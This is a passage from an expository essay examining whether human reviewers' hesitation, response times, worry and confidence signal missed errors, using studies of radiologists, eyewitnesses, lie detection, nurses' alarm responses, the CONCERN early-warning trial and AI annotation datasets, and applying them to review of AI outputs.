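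DiGirolamo and colleagues conclude that radiologists detect nodules non-consciously. They attribute this ability to training because six people without medical training showed no significant difference in looking time. But this result doesn't establish that training is responsible, because the untrained group also looked slightly longer at the nodules (197 milliseconds against 180), and six people are too few to rule out a modest effect. Establishing the role of training would require a direct test of whether the difference was larger for radiologists than for untrained people.

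It is still unclear whether hospitals can use such a signal. Popular Science's *Pigeons are surprisingly good at detecting cancer* reports that DiGirolamo hopes to feed gaze and pupil data into AI models so that they can learn how radiologists respond to abnormalities even when they call a scan normal. Other researchers have built an AI system that compares where a radiologist looked with what the radiologist reported, and suggests chest X-ray findings that may have been missed. According to the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), the researchers tested it in 2025 on artificial errors and had not yet validated it with radiologists in clinical conditions. An artificial error made by deleting a finding from a correct report may be easier to catch than a real one, because the radiologist who supplied the gaze data had seen the problem.

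### Hesitant eyewitnesses

Police and courts have treated hesitation as evidence for longer. A witness at a line-up either picks someone or says that the culprit isn't there. In experiments, people watch a staged crime and then see a line-up that may not include the culprit, so the researchers know which witnesses are right.

Wixted and Wells (2017), in *The Relationship Between Eyewitness Confidence and Identification Accuracy*, conclude that if the police run the first line-up properly, witnesses who are highly confident about a suspect are usually right, and hesitant ones are wrong much more often. The line-up should contain only one suspect, who shouldn't stand out from the others. The officer in charge shouldn't know which person is the suspect, and should warn the witness that the culprit may be absent.

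The timing of questions about doubt matters a great deal. Wells and Bradfield (1998, *"Good, You Identified the Suspect"*) studied eyewitnesses who had all identified the wrong person. Those who then heard a casual remark confirming their choice remembered having been more certain than those who heard nothing. An organisation that asks reviewers about their doubts after an item has passed or failed may get answers influenced by the outcome.

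Real cases show that this kind of doubt can disappear by the time a witness testifies. Garrett (2011), in *Convicting the Innocent*, examined 161 trials in which mistaken eyewitnesses helped convict people whom DNA tests later cleared. In 57% of them, the trial record showed that the witness had been uncertain at an earlier identification, yet many of these witnesses were confident in front of the jury. We can't calculate a likelihood ratio from this, because Garrett studied only wrongful convictions and we would also need to know how often witnesses hesitated when they were right.

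For a while, response time looked like it might provide a simple rule for judging eyewitness identifications. *Automaticity and Eyewitness Accuracy* (Dunning and Perretta, 2002) reported four studies in which witnesses who picked someone within about 10 to 12 seconds were right nearly 90% of the time, while slower ones were right about half the time. Even so, slowness would have been a fairly modest sign of error. If half the witnesses were fast and half were slow, 83% of the wrong identifications and 36% of the right ones would be slow, a likelihood ratio of 2.3.

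A larger test did not support the rule. Weber, Brewer and colleagues (2004), in *Eyewitness Identification Accuracy and Response Latency*, analysed data from 3,213 witnesses in several experiments. Accurate witnesses were faster on average, but the response-time cutoff that best separated right from wrong answers ranged from 5 to 29 seconds across experiments, and even the best cutoff often separated them poorly. A software company that found the best cutoff for one team and one type of code should expect to have to find a new one for another team or type of code.

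These results mostly concern witnesses who picked someone, and a reviewer's approval is more like saying that the culprit isn't in the line-up. Brewer and Wells (2006), in *The Confidence-Accuracy Relationship in Eyewitness Identification*, tested 1,200 people and found that confidence tracked accuracy well among those who made a choice but hardly at all among those who rejected the line-up. One possible reason is that rejecting a line-up combines judgements about each face into one answer and one confidence rating, and approving a 40-page document combines even more judgements.

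### The case of unconscious lie detection

The most useful warning comes from research on lies. People are poor at telling when someone is lying, but ten Brinke, Stimson and Carney (2014), in *Some Evidence for Unconscious Lie Detection*, proposed that they do better unconsciously. Participants watched videos of an interviewer questioning suspects about a stolen $100 bill. Some of the suspects had taken it, but all denied it. When asked directly, the participants correctly identified only 43% of the liars and 48% of the truth-tellers.

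The researchers then used an indirect measure, timing how quickly participants sorted words such as "deceitful" and "honest" when the task paired those words with particular suspects. *The Unconscious Mind Can Detect a Liar*, a release from the Association for Psychological Science, reports that participants tended to associate words about deception with the suspects who were lying. A second experiment gave similar results, and participants seemed to know something about who was lying that they couldn't put into words.

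Franz and von Luxburg (2015) replied in *No Evidence for Unconscious Lie Detection*. They accepted that the average response times differed, but asked how well anyone could use a participant's times to tell a liar from a truth-teller. They tried several ways of combining the trials, but the times for liars and truth-tellers always overlapped so much that "no good classification could be obtained", according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Response Times Do Not Imply Accurate Unconscious Lie Detection*. Ten Brinke and colleagues declined to submit a rebuttal and said they hoped methodological experts would refine the ways of comparing conscious and non-conscious classification.

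To see why a real difference can be so useless, suppose response times for sound items and defective items follow two normal distributions with the same spread. Let *d* be the distance between their averages, measured in standard deviations. If we have equal numbers of each and want to guess which group an item came from, the best cutoff is halfway between the averages. Each average is then *d*/2 from the cutoff, so the share of correct guesses is

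accuracy = Φ(*d*/2),

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below *x*.

If *d* is 0.2, the accuracy for a single item is Φ(0.1), or 54%, compared with 50% by chance. More data would make us surer that the difference exists, but the accuracy would still be 54%. A difference of this size would typically give a *p*-value of about 0.005 with 400 items in each group and below 0.00001 with 1,000 in each.

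Published effect sizes can hide this problem, because researchers often average over trials before calculating them. Suppose each person takes an average of 10 milliseconds longer on defective items, and their individual times have a standard deviation of 100 milliseconds. For a single item, *d* is 0.1 and the accuracy is 52%. Now suppose 30 people each judge 100 items of each kind, and we compare their averages. Averaging cancels most of the random variation, so the difference becomes about 0.7 of its standard deviation across people, with *p* below 0.001. Someone who put 0.7 into the formula would wrongly expect an accuracy of 64% for a single item.

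The same caution applies to the finding that the radiologists looked at missed nodules for 53 milliseconds longer. If their looking times at single locations had a standard deviation of 150 milliseconds (an invented figure), *d* would be about 0.35 and the accuracy 57%. The confidence gaps in Mata's studies also compare averages for each person, so they don't directly measure how well a single rating would separate a right answer from a wrong one.

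In real review work, sound items far outnumber defective ones. Accuracy is then the wrong measure, because if 1% of items are defective, a reviewer who approves everything is 99% accurate. The table uses the earlier example of 10,000 approved items with 100 defects, on the assumption that second reviewers read every item that took longer to approve than a cutoff time, which 20% of the sound items exceed.

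| *d* for a single item | Accuracy with equal groups | Defects found, out of 100 | Items read for each defect found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 20 | 100 |
| 0.2 | 54% | 26 | 77 |
| 0.5 | 60% | 37 | 55 |
| 1 | 69% | 56 | 36 |
| 2 | 84% | 88 | 24 |

With a *d* of 0.2, the second reviewers would do slightly better than by picking approved items at random. That small gain might be useful if the response times took no extra effort to collect and the second reviews were going to happen anyway, but it wouldn't justify telling anyone that a particular approval looked suspicious.

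Franz and von Luxburg later worked with Meyen and colleagues on a more general test in *Advancing Research on Unconscious Priming* (2022). The paper examines experiments in which people barely see a stimulus and can't say what it was, yet respond faster or slower because of it. Researchers usually found that direct answers about the stimulus were close to chance while the effect on response times was statistically significant, and concluded that the response times contained more information than the answers. Meyen and colleagues point out that this reasoning applies different standards, judging direct answers by their accuracy on single trials but response times only by whether their averages differ.

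Meyen and colleagues propose comparing direct answers and response times on the same task. Researchers use each response time to guess the stimulus's category, for example by assigning times above the person's median to one category and times below it to the other. They then compare the accuracy of those guesses with the accuracy of the direct answers. If both are 52% accurate, there is no hidden knowledge to explain, even if only the response-time result is statistically significant. Meyen and colleagues repeated part of a landmark experiment, reanalysed 15 influential studies, and concluded that many of the original interpretations needed to change.

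Response times are useful to a review process if they add information about the items that reviewers approved. They don't need to be more accurate than the verdicts, because the organisation already has the verdicts and can use both. This test differs slightly from the one that Meyen and colleagues set, and a weak signal could pass it but fail theirs. A signal that merely repeats the verdict could be quite accurate overall and still add nothing. Both tests require evidence from guesses about single items.

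### One reviewer and one item

Frey and De Neys give some reason to doubt that an organisation could get around weak average effects by finding reviewers whose hesitation is the most informative across different kinds of material. Students who became less confident when they got one type of puzzle wrong were hardly more likely to do so on another type. Only one pair of puzzle types showed a statistically significant correlation, and it was just 0.16. About 18% of the students showed a drop in confidence on every type they got wrong, 13% on none, and 21% on exactly half.

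Each student saw only two tricky puzzles of each type, so some of the inconsistency must be noise. Rahnev found the same problem with measures of metacognition, which were unstable even with hundreds of trials. A reviewer whose doubts are informative about legal text may or may not have informative doubts about code, and finding out would take a lot of data on both.

*Errors in visual search* found that when targets were clearly visible, misses were almost entirely random, so someone who overlooked a target once wouldn't necessarily overlook it again. When targets were faint, people missed more of them consistently. A second reviewer could therefore catch many of the clearly visible problems that the first reviewer missed, whether or not the first had hesitated. Consistent misses are harder to catch, because a second reviewer with similar eyesight and training may miss the same things. Drawing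 attention to the faint targets reduced these misses somewhat.

Averaging hesitation over several reviewers would make it more informative about a single item. If the reviewers' random variation is independent, *d* grows with the square root of the number of reviewers, so 25 people with a *d* of 0.2 each would together reach a *d* of 1. But few organisations could afford 25 reviewers for every item, and those with enough money would learn more by asking the reviewers what was wrong with each item.

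Averaging review times over many items is easier, but it can require very large samples. Suppose a company tries to find out whether one AI model's code contains more defects than another's by comparing how long reviewers spend on each. If 5% of the first model's approved items and 1% of the second's are defective, and *d* is again 0.2, the average times will differ by only 0.008 standard deviations. The company would need about 245,000 approved items from each model for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The experiments avoid this problem because the researchers know which items are defective and can compare them directly with sound ones.

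Seeded defects would give an organisation the same advantage. To have an 80% chance of detecting a *d* of 0.2, it would need about 400 seeded defects that reviewers had approved and 400 approved sound items of similar length and difficulty. If reviewers caught 31% of the seeded defects, as in the earlier example, it would have to plant about 580 to get 400 misses. It could then say with some confidence that its reviewers slow down over defects they approve. But given one approved defect and one approved sound item, it would correctly identify the defect from the review times only about 56% of the time.

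## Hospital alarms, nurses' worry and a randomised trial

Nursing on a hospital ward resembles review work more closely than most laboratory tasks do. A nurse watches several patients who are mostly fine, sometimes senses that something is wrong without being able to say what, and has to decide whether to disturb a doctor. The hospital then records whether the patient recovered, moved to intensive care or died, so researchers can check whether the nurse's behaviour gave any warning.

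### Slow answers to alarms

Bedside monitors sound an alarm when a reading such as heart rate or blood oxygen leaves a set range. Bonafide and colleagues analysed video of 38 nurses caring for 100 patients at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia. HealthDay's *Chronic Alarm Fatigue Key Determinant of Response Time* (2017) reports 11,745 alarms, 50 of them critical. Nurses responded to the critical alarms in about a minute on average, but a typical response took 10.4 minutes.

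Almost all of the alarms were valid, meaning the monitor's reading was correct, but less than 1% called for any action, according to AHRQ PSNet's *Video analysis of factors associated with response time to physiologic monitor alarms* (2017), a summary from the US government's patient safety site. That makes the ten-minute response time look less like neglect. The gap between one minute and ten suggests that nurses could often tell which alarms were serious before they reached the bedside, perhaps from the kind of alarm or from what they knew about the patient.

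A slow response to an alarm was therefore a sign that nothing serious was wrong, the opposite of what a slow approval is supposed to mean in AI oversight. If a hospital sent a second nurse to every alarm that the first had answered slowly, the second nurse would mostly be checking on children with nothing seriously wrong.

Response times also depend on how much a nurse trusts the alarms. *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time*, an earlier study from a children's hospital, notes that over 90% of alarms in children's intensive care and over 70% in adult intensive care are irrelevant to the patient's safety. In psychology experiments, people exposed to many false alarms quickly learn to ignore them or answer more slowly. The hospital study found the same pattern on real wards, where nurses took longer to respond if they had recently heard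 more alarms that needed no action. Distrust may not be the only cause, since a nurse whose patients set off many alarms probably also has more to do. Nurses were also slower at the end of the working day, according to HealthDay, and none of these delays expresses a doubt about the patient.

Even a fast response can be misleading. *The heuristics of nurse responsiveness to critical patient monitor and ventilator alarms* describes a newborn intensive care unit where nurses were already in the room for 35% of critical alarms, many of which their own care had probably set off. These nurses also said they responded faster when parents were present, whereas a study in a children's hospital found faster responses when parents were absent. An organisation that wanted to correct response times for such circumstances couldn't safely use a correction developed elsewhere.

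A coding agent's permission requests resemble these alarms. A programmer who takes four minutes to answer one may be studying the command or finishing an email. A quick dismissal is just as ambiguous, because a doctor who closes a drug warning after one second may not have read it, or may have dealt with the same warning for the same patient yesterday.

One remedy is a graded alarm, which shows how likely trouble is instead of only sounding or staying silent. Suppose a monitor sounds 2,000 alarms, of which 20 are emergencies, so each alarm has a 1% chance of being real. If the monitor marks 100 of them red, and those include 15 of the emergencies, a red alarm has a 15% chance of being real and an ordinary one about 0.3%. Nurses could then sensibly run to the red alarms and respond more slowly to the rest. Anyone analysing their response times would need to know which kind of alarm each nurse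 had seen.

### Asking nurses how worried they are

People can also grade their own concern when they pass it to someone else. In *The fifth vital sign?* (Romero-Brufau, Gaines and colleagues, 2019), nurses on four wards at the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota rated their worry about each patient from 0 to 4 at the start of every shift, and updated the rating whenever it changed. A score of 0 or 1 meant the nurse didn't think the patient was deteriorating, and scores of 2 to 4 meant increasing worry that the patient was. The researchers developed the scale with about 150 ward staff, who found five levels clearer than seven. The researchers collected 93% of the expected forms, covering 31,159 patient-shifts (one patient during one shift).

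High scores were rare, with nurses giving a 3 or 4 only 82 times at the start of a shift. But these scores strongly predicted transfer to intensive care in the next 24 hours. The likelihood ratio was 17.8 for a score of 3 or 4, and 40.4 for a score of 4. Few of the signals in laboratory experiments are nearly as informative.

Transfers to intensive care were so uncommon that, even with these ratios, most patients whose nurses were worried were not transferred. The risk of transfer rose from the usual 0.15% per patient-day to 2.6% after a worry score of 3 or 4 and 5.8% after a 4, so about 94% of patients with the highest score did not go to intensive care within a day. If reviewers of AI outputs achieved a ratio of 17.8 on approved items with a 1% defect rate, about 15% of the items that worried them would be defective, and second reviewers would read fewer than seven items for each defect.

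The nurses look much better by another standard. Romero-Brufau and colleagues asked teams of three to review 492 cases in which a nurse had been seriously worried. The teams judged that in 77% of them the patient had been deteriorating and would have benefited from a doctor's visit. Many of these patients presumably got better on the ward. The teams didn't know the nurse's score, but they could read the medical record, which may have shown that the nurse had raised a concern. Still, the two results show that how useful a worry seems depends heavily on what counts as being right. A company that counted only serious failures after deployment would classify many of its reviewers' justified concerns as false alarms.

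Some of the score's predictive power may also come from the nurses' own actions. Within 24 hours of a nurse raising a score to 4, there was a 63% chance of a call to the rapid response team, specialists who come quickly to patients in trouble. But worry is the most common reason for calling that team, so the score partly predicts what worried nurses will do. Transfer to intensive care is a better test because other people have to agree to it, although a nurse's call may prompt them to consider it.

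The score also reflects everything the nurse could see, such as a racing pulse. To find out what worry adds, researchers would need to compare patients whose readings looked equally bad. The score predicted transfers better than most published early warning scores do, and Romero-Brufau and colleagues infer from this that nurses recognise patterns beyond the vital signs. The comparison is suggestive, but the published scores came from other hospitals with other patients.

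It is also unclear whether two nurses would worry about the same patients. For 611 patient-shifts, a senior nurse gave an independent score, and the two nurses agreed 93% of the time on whether the patient was deteriorating. They would have agreed about 96% of the time if each had picked about 2% of patients at random, which is roughly how often nurses on these wards started a shift worried. But the senior nurses may have scored an unusually difficult group of patients, which would make 93% more impressive.

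The nurses rarely kept their worries to themselves. The table shows what happened when a score rose during a shift.

| New score | Times a score rose to this level | Nurse called a provider | Provider came to the bedside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,025 | 93% | 29% |
| 3 | 313 | 97% | 38% |
| 4 | 92 | 98% | 43% |

The provider was usually a physician assistant, nurse practitioner or junior doctor. Some may have dealt with the problem by telephone, for instance by ordering a test. But the reviewers thought most of the serious worries deserved a visit, and even at the highest level more than half didn't get one. As in the GPT-4o case, the people closest to the problem had spoken up. The score was not part of the medical record, and the researchers had not explicitly told providers about it, so a nurse who called about a 4 had to explain in words how it differed from a 2.

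Nurses' worry can be hard to convey. Douw, Schoonhoven and colleagues (2015), in *Nurses' worry or concern and early recognition of deteriorating patients*, reviewed 18 studies and found 37 signs that made nurses worry, with or without a change in vital signs. Some were physical, such as noisy breathing or cold feet. Others were vaguer, such as a patient being "just a bit paler", pressing the buzzer more often or having a strange look in the eyes. Some nurses simply knew that something was wrong.

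Researchers found these vague reasons when they interviewed nurses or observed their work. None of the five studies that analysed calls to rapid response teams listed a nurse's general impression of the patient, a gut feeling, or the patient's own sense of being unwell among the reasons for a call. Nurses may translate a hunch into a symptom before they call, or the call record may have no place for a hunch. Nurses may also give hunches more weight in hindsight than they did at the time. If nurses do translate their hunches, a hospital that studied only its call records would conclude that they worry about little besides symptoms.

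Some hospitals let nurses call the team on worry alone, but Douw and colleagues found it unclear whether this improves patients' outcomes.

### Inferring worry from what nurses record

The CONCERN system (Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by RNs, or registered nurses) is designed to detect a nurse's worry without asking about it. Rossetti, Knaplund and colleagues (2021) explain the reasoning in *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors for Exploiting the Signal Gain*. Nurses have to record certain observations at certain intervals. Anything they record beyond that minimum reflects a choice, and a nurse who keeps going back to a patient probably has a reason.

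Suppose a ward's policy is to check vital signs every six hours, and a nurse starts checking one patient every two. The patient's heart rate is about 60, normal for many people, but it is usually about 90, so the nurse withholds a scheduled dose of metoprolol, a drug that slows the heart. No reading has crossed an alarm limit, but the record now contains several extra checks and a withheld dose.

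The software turns such a record into a set of counts. The 2021 version tracked how often nurses measured things like breathing rate and blood pressure, ignoring the values themselves, and how often they attached a comment to a reading. It also tracked whether they gave extra medicines, withheld scheduled ones or wrote a note. It counted entries made at common times separately from those made at uncommon times, and searched the notes for 21 topics, including chest pain and general concern.

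Leaving out the values can reveal problems that are hard to see in them. A patient's blood oxygen may stay normal only because a nurse keeps turning up the oxygen supply. Nurses told the researchers that they often add a comment to the oxygen reading to alert a doctor to this, but doctors and other staff rarely look at such comments. The comments accumulate while the reading still looks normal.

Next, a statistical model learns which patterns of recording tend to come before a patient deteriorates. The developers trained the version used in the trial on 217,166 past hospital stays for which they knew whether the patient had later died, had a cardiac arrest, developed sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) or moved unexpectedly to intensive care. According to the trial report, Rossetti and colleagues' *Real-time surveillance system for patient deterioration* (Nature Medicine, April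 2025), the system processes the past 24 hours of each patient's record every hour, using models suited to that patient's situation, such as having spent five hours in intensive care on a Friday night. It then shows a green, yellow or red icon for low, increased or high risk over the next 24 hours.

The icon appears next to the patient's name on the list that nurses and doctors see when they log in. It doesn't interrupt anyone. Double-clicking it opens a screen with the factors behind the score, the score's trend over up to 72 hours, and a comparison with other patients.

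Nurses do not report being worried at any point in this process. The model learns to predict patients' outcomes, and the developers interpret the patterns it uses as signs of concern. Nobody has shown that nurses felt worried when the icon turned red, though the developers had good reasons for their interpretation, and some of the 17 nurses and six doctors who tried a prototype said that the patterns matched how they worked. Comparing CONCERN's scores with ratings like the Mayo Clinic's for the same patients would test the interpretation directly.

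The developers compared CONCERN with two standard early warning scores, MEWS and NEWS, which give points for abnormal vital signs. A red CONCERN score was about as informative about an event 48 hours away as a high MEWS or NEWS score was about an event 6 hours away. The often repeated claim that CONCERN gives 42 hours' more warning comes from this comparison, which doesn't show that the icon turns red 42 hours before the other scores rise for a typical patient. The result also depends on where the developers put the cutoffs, since giving the top score only to the most extreme cases makes that score more informative.

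### The trial

Rossetti's team randomly assigned 74 hospital units to show the CONCERN icon or to continue with usual care, 37 in each group. The units were in four hospitals in two health systems in the north-eastern United States, and each system took part for a year between October 2020 and October 2022. The analysis covered 60,893 hospital stays and excluded patients in palliative care or with do-not-resuscitate orders.

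| Outcome | CONCERN units (33,024 stays) | Usual care (27,869 stays) | Adjusted ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths in hospital | 181 | 265 | 0.644 |
| Sepsis | 1,461 | 1,578 | 0.925 |
| Cardiac arrest | 123 | 128 | 0.843 (not significant) |
| Unexpected transfer to intensive care | 505 | 377 | 1.249 |

These counts come from the preprint, *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System* (Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues, 2024). The ratios are hazard ratios, which compare risk at any given moment of a hospital stay, so patients in CONCERN units had a 35.6% lower risk of dying. NEJM Journal Watch, which summarises medical research for doctors, reports that in absolute terms deaths fell from 0.95% to 0.55%, or one fewer death for every 250 patients.

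Hospital stays were also shorter, though by less than the team first announced. The preprint gave a ratio of 0.914, and a Columbia University Irving Medical Center press release, *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives*, reported a reduction of more than half a day. The team published a correction in 2026. *Clinical Surveillance Technologies in Nonintensive Care Unit Hospital Settings* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the corrected ratio as 0.96, a reduction of about 4%.

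The extra transfers to intensive care are harder to interpret, because they might mean that more patients deteriorated seriously or that staff noticed the deterioration sooner. The fall in deaths favours the second explanation, which the trial's team prefers. But the trial's protocol, *The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support*, had listed unexpected transfers among the bad outcomes the system was meant to reduce. The team interpreted the increase as a benefit only after seeing it. Yin and colleagues warn against treating transfers as good or bad in themselves, and recommend reading them together with deaths and other outcomes.

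More transfers could also have made the fall in deaths look larger than it was. The preprint describes the deaths it counts as cases where death was the patient's first bad event, so someone who moved unexpectedly to intensive care and died there would count as a transfer. At the usual-care rates, the CONCERN units would have had about 314 deaths and 447 transfers. They had 133 fewer deaths and 58 more transfers, so counting some deaths as transfers can't explain the whole difference in the raw counts. It could explain more of the difference in the adjusted ratios, which imply about 100 fewer deaths and 100 more transfers. But to explain all of it, nearly every extra transfer would have to involve a patient who would otherwise have died without one. Relabelling probably accounts for at most some of the fall in deaths.

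Patients in the CONCERN units were also slightly healthier to begin with. They averaged 3.1 on a standard index of other illnesses, compared with 3.5 for patients under usual care. The team adjusted for this difference and for age, sex, race, ethnicity and hospital system.

The trial is still the best evidence that collecting traces of people's concern can improve outcomes. But it tested a package that included the icon, the explanations behind it, training sessions, posters and a team of doctors and nurses who could act on what they saw. Any prominent reminder to look again at certain patients might have helped. To isolate the value of the nurses' behaviour, a trial would need a third group of units with the same icon driven only by vital signs.

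Similar packages haven't always worked. Yin and colleagues combined the trials of other predictive systems on ordinary wards and found no clear effect on deaths. The estimated odds ratio was 1.22, slightly worse than usual care, but the range of 0.61 to 2.31 includes both a large benefit and serious harm. The researchers suggest that the results may depend on how a system presents its warnings and who has to respond, as well as how accurately it predicts.

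Nurses might also have charted differently once they knew that charting could turn an icon red, so the original plan allowed for a new version of the model every three months. After checking the model's performance at the first health system, the team decided it didn't need updating and used the same version throughout. This is mildly reassuring about a tool that nurses had used for about a year and that was meant to help their patients. Reviewers who thought their employer was using the data to judge them might react differently.

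### What charting adds to vital signs

Nurses' charting is useful only if it adds to the vital signs a hospital already has. *Enhancing prediction of inpatient deterioration by combining clinical and nurse concern features* (Wan, Abdelrahman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether it does, using records of 63,285 intensive care patients from a database covering 208 American hospitals. The researchers tried to predict, 12 hours ahead, which patients would die or have a cardiac arrest.

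Their main measure was the F-measure, which combines the share of deteriorating patients that a method catches (*R*) with the share of its warnings that turn out to be right (*P*):

F = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

It is high only if both shares are high.

| Information used | F-measure | Deteriorating patients caught | Warnings that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vital signs (MEWS) | 0.16 | 24% | 12% |
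| How often nurses recorded observations | 0.19 | 23% | 19% |
| Both | 0.25 | 28% | 26% |

Counting the nurses' entries worked at least as well as scoring the vital signs, and using both worked best. With both, staff would check about four patients to find one who was deteriorating, compared with about eight using vital signs alone. They would still miss 72% of the patients who went on to die or have an arrest.

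The comparison gives the combined method an advantage, though. Wan and colleagues scored vital signs alone with the standard MEWS points and a fixed cutoff, but for the other two methods they trained a statistical model on the data. In the combined method, the model could therefore also learn how much weight to give each vital sign. Some of the rise from 0.16 to 0.25 may come from this training and not from the nurses' entries. Comparing charting alone (0.19) with the combined method (0.25) is fairer because both were trained, but it shows what vital signs add to charting. Measuring what charting adds to vital signs would require a trained model of vital signs alone.

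The 2021 study by Rossetti and colleagues provides better evidence on this point. On its own, a red CONCERN score was associated with about 13 times the hazard of deterioration of a green score. When the researchers added MEWS and NEWS to the analysis, the figure fell to 6.7. This suggests that much of CONCERN's predictive power was independent of the vital signs, though part of it overlapped with them.

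Extra entries in a patient's record may not reflect unspoken worry. Hospitals routinely observe sicker patients more often, and a doctor who suspects internal bleeding may order hourly checks. The nurse who carries them out will make many extra entries without any private doubt. In Wan and colleagues' data, patients who deteriorated had an average of 37.5 heart rate entries, compared with 24.7 for the others. That difference could reflect nurses' instincts, doctors' orders or intensive care routines. The average number of notes was 1.3 in both groups.

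CONCERN's developers try to distinguish observations nurses chose to make from routine ones by looking for entries at unusual times and for behaviour beyond what policy requires. Timing is only a rough guide, because nurses sometimes enter a batch of observations hours after making them, though the developers say software can detect this. They also found breathing rate especially informative, because it is the only vital sign staff usually measure by hand, so an extra reading takes effort that an automatic heart rate reading does not.

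For an AI review process, this suggests looking at what reviewers do as well as how long they take. Rerunning a test or reopening a file after reading it is a bit like a nurse taking an extra breathing rate, and is less likely than a long pause to have an unrelated cause, such as a lunch break. But a company would also have to separate the checks reviewers chose to make from routine ones. If its policy requires two test runs for any change to the payment system, the second run isn't evidence of the reviewer's state of mind.

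### Why nurses' worry may be unusually informative

Romero-Brufau and colleagues point out that nurses work in conditions that help people learn to recognise patterns, because they observe patients closely and repeatedly and get quick, consistent feedback. A nurse who worries about a patient at noon may well know by evening whether the worry was justified. Reviewers confirmed 68% of the worries of nurses with less than a year's experience and 79% of other nurses' worries, so experience seems to matter.

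Most people who review AI outputs have much less to learn from. A labeller typically compares two answers once, moves on to an unrelated prompt and never hears whether the choice was sensible. The labeller can't notice a change since yesterday, as a nurse can when a patient's heart rate drops from its usual 90 to 60. If a reviewer approves a report containing an invented legal citation, months may pass before anyone discovers it, and the reviewer may never find out.

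The lack of known outcomes also makes it harder to build a system like CONCERN. Its developers could learn which charting patterns mattered because hospitals record every death and transfer. An organisation that doesn't know which of its approved items were defective can't learn which reviewer habits are associated with defects. Seeded defects would supply some known outcomes, but far fewer than a hospital's records do.

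Some review work is closer to nursing. A programmer who uses the same coding agent on the same project every day learns what its work normally looks like, and a failed test can confirm a suspicion within minutes. That programmer's unease about an odd-looking change probably deserves more weight than a labeller's unease about one answer in a batch of 500. But tests give fast feedback only about the faults they cover, so the programmer may develop good instincts about crashes and poor ones about security holes that nobody finds for a year.

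## Confidence, abstention and disagreement in annotation data

Annotators, who label data for training and testing AI models, get far less feedback than nurses, but their forms often let them express more doubt than an "approve" button does. They may be able to declare a tie, answer "unsure", rate their confidence or mark different qualities separately, and several annotators may judge the same item.

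### What the datasets record

MultiPref, a public dataset of preferences between AI answers, is unusually detailed. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) reports that 227 people judged 10,461 pairs of answers to 5,323 prompts. Two experts with a graduate degree in a relevant field and two ordinary crowdworkers judged each pair. They picked an answer or declared a tie, said whether their preference was clear or slight, and gave reasons. They also compared the answers separately on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness. The dataset includes the time they spent on each pair.

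The safety dataset DICES has far more raters per item. In *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023), 123 Americans rated the same 350 conversations, in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe. Raters answered "yes", "no" or "unsure" to 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation and similar problems. The researchers dropped 19 raters for poor work, leaving 104 ratings of each conversation. They also recorded rating times but used them to find raters who had rushed, not those who had hesitated.

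Annotators for the safety dataset *BeaverTails* (2023) rated their confidence in each label. They agreed 82% of the time on whether an answer was safe, but only 62% of the time on which of two answers was more helpful.

### Confidence and soft labels

Annotators' confidence ratings are usually reliable, according to studies cited in *Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* (2025). But unskilled annotators tend to overestimate themselves and very skilled ones to underestimate themselves. An organisation that sent low-confidence approvals to second review might therefore recheck too many approvals from its very skilled annotators and too few from its unskilled ones.

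*Don't Waste a Single Annotation* (2023) proposes correcting each annotator's stated confidence according to how often other people agree with them at that level. If Carla's colleagues agree with 70% of the labels she is very sure about, and Dev's agree with 90% of the labels he is only fairly sure about, Dev's "fairly sure" counts for more than Carla's "very sure". But agreement doesn't measure accuracy. If Carla is the only person who checks citations, she will look overconfident whenever she catches an invented one. The correction also needs many annotators to label the same items. It gave the worst results of any method tested in *Efficient Annotator Reliability Assessment and Sample Weighting for Knowledge-Based Misinformation Detection* (2024), where annotators worked in pairs.

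Developers can train a model on confidence by using soft labels. A hard label simply marks an item as unsafe, while a soft label might give it an 80% chance of being unsafe. If the label is *q* and the model's estimate is *p*, training typically tries to minimise

loss = −*q* ln *p* − (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *p*),

which is lowest when *p* equals *q*. A hard label (*q* = 1) keeps pushing the estimate towards 100%, whereas a soft label of 0.8 pulls it towards 80%.

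The value of *q* can come from one person's confidence, the share of annotators who chose a label, or "unsure" answers. In *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026), people said which digits an image might show, and someone who was unsure about a third of the options got an uncertainty score of 0.33.

Soft labels seem to make a model's confidence more accurate without reliably improving its answers. In the misinformation study, soft labels brought the models' confidence closer to their accuracy, but the basic models classified posts more accurately with hard labels. The best models combined soft labels with extra weight for reliable annotators. *Crowd-Calibrator* (2024) found only slight improvements when each item had few annotations. Soft labels can also pass on annotators' biases. *Learning with Confidence* (2024) studies what happens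 when annotators consistently give miscalibrated probabilities, such as ones that are too high.

MultiPref's "clear" and "slight" labels are a related signal, but they measure the strength of a preference rather than confidence in it, since an annotator can be certain that one answer is only slightly better. When Kaufmann and colleagues trained reward models to treat clear preferences as stronger than slight ones, the average score on a separate benchmark rose by only 0.6 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Agreement among the four annotators was a more useful signal.

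### What a tie or a skip means

A labeller may declare a tie for several reasons, only some of which justify a second review. They may think that both answers are excellent, that both are terrible, or that the difference is too small to matter. They may also not understand the subject, or may be tired and want to move on.

Forms often combine several of these meanings in one option. In *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026), annotators could choose "Tie" if two answers were equally good, or "Both bad / cannot judge". An annotator who chose the second option might have found a serious error in each answer or had no idea whether either was right. With separate options, an organisation could send answers with errors to someone who can fix them, and answers the annotator couldn't judge to someone who knows the subject.

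Even when annotators abstain, developers may discard the information. Ties make up about 26% of MultiPref's annotations, and Kaufmann and colleagues left them out of training. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a preference dataset with three to five annotators per item, excludes any item for which even one annotator chose "Neither response is valid", so the reward model cannot learn from those objections.

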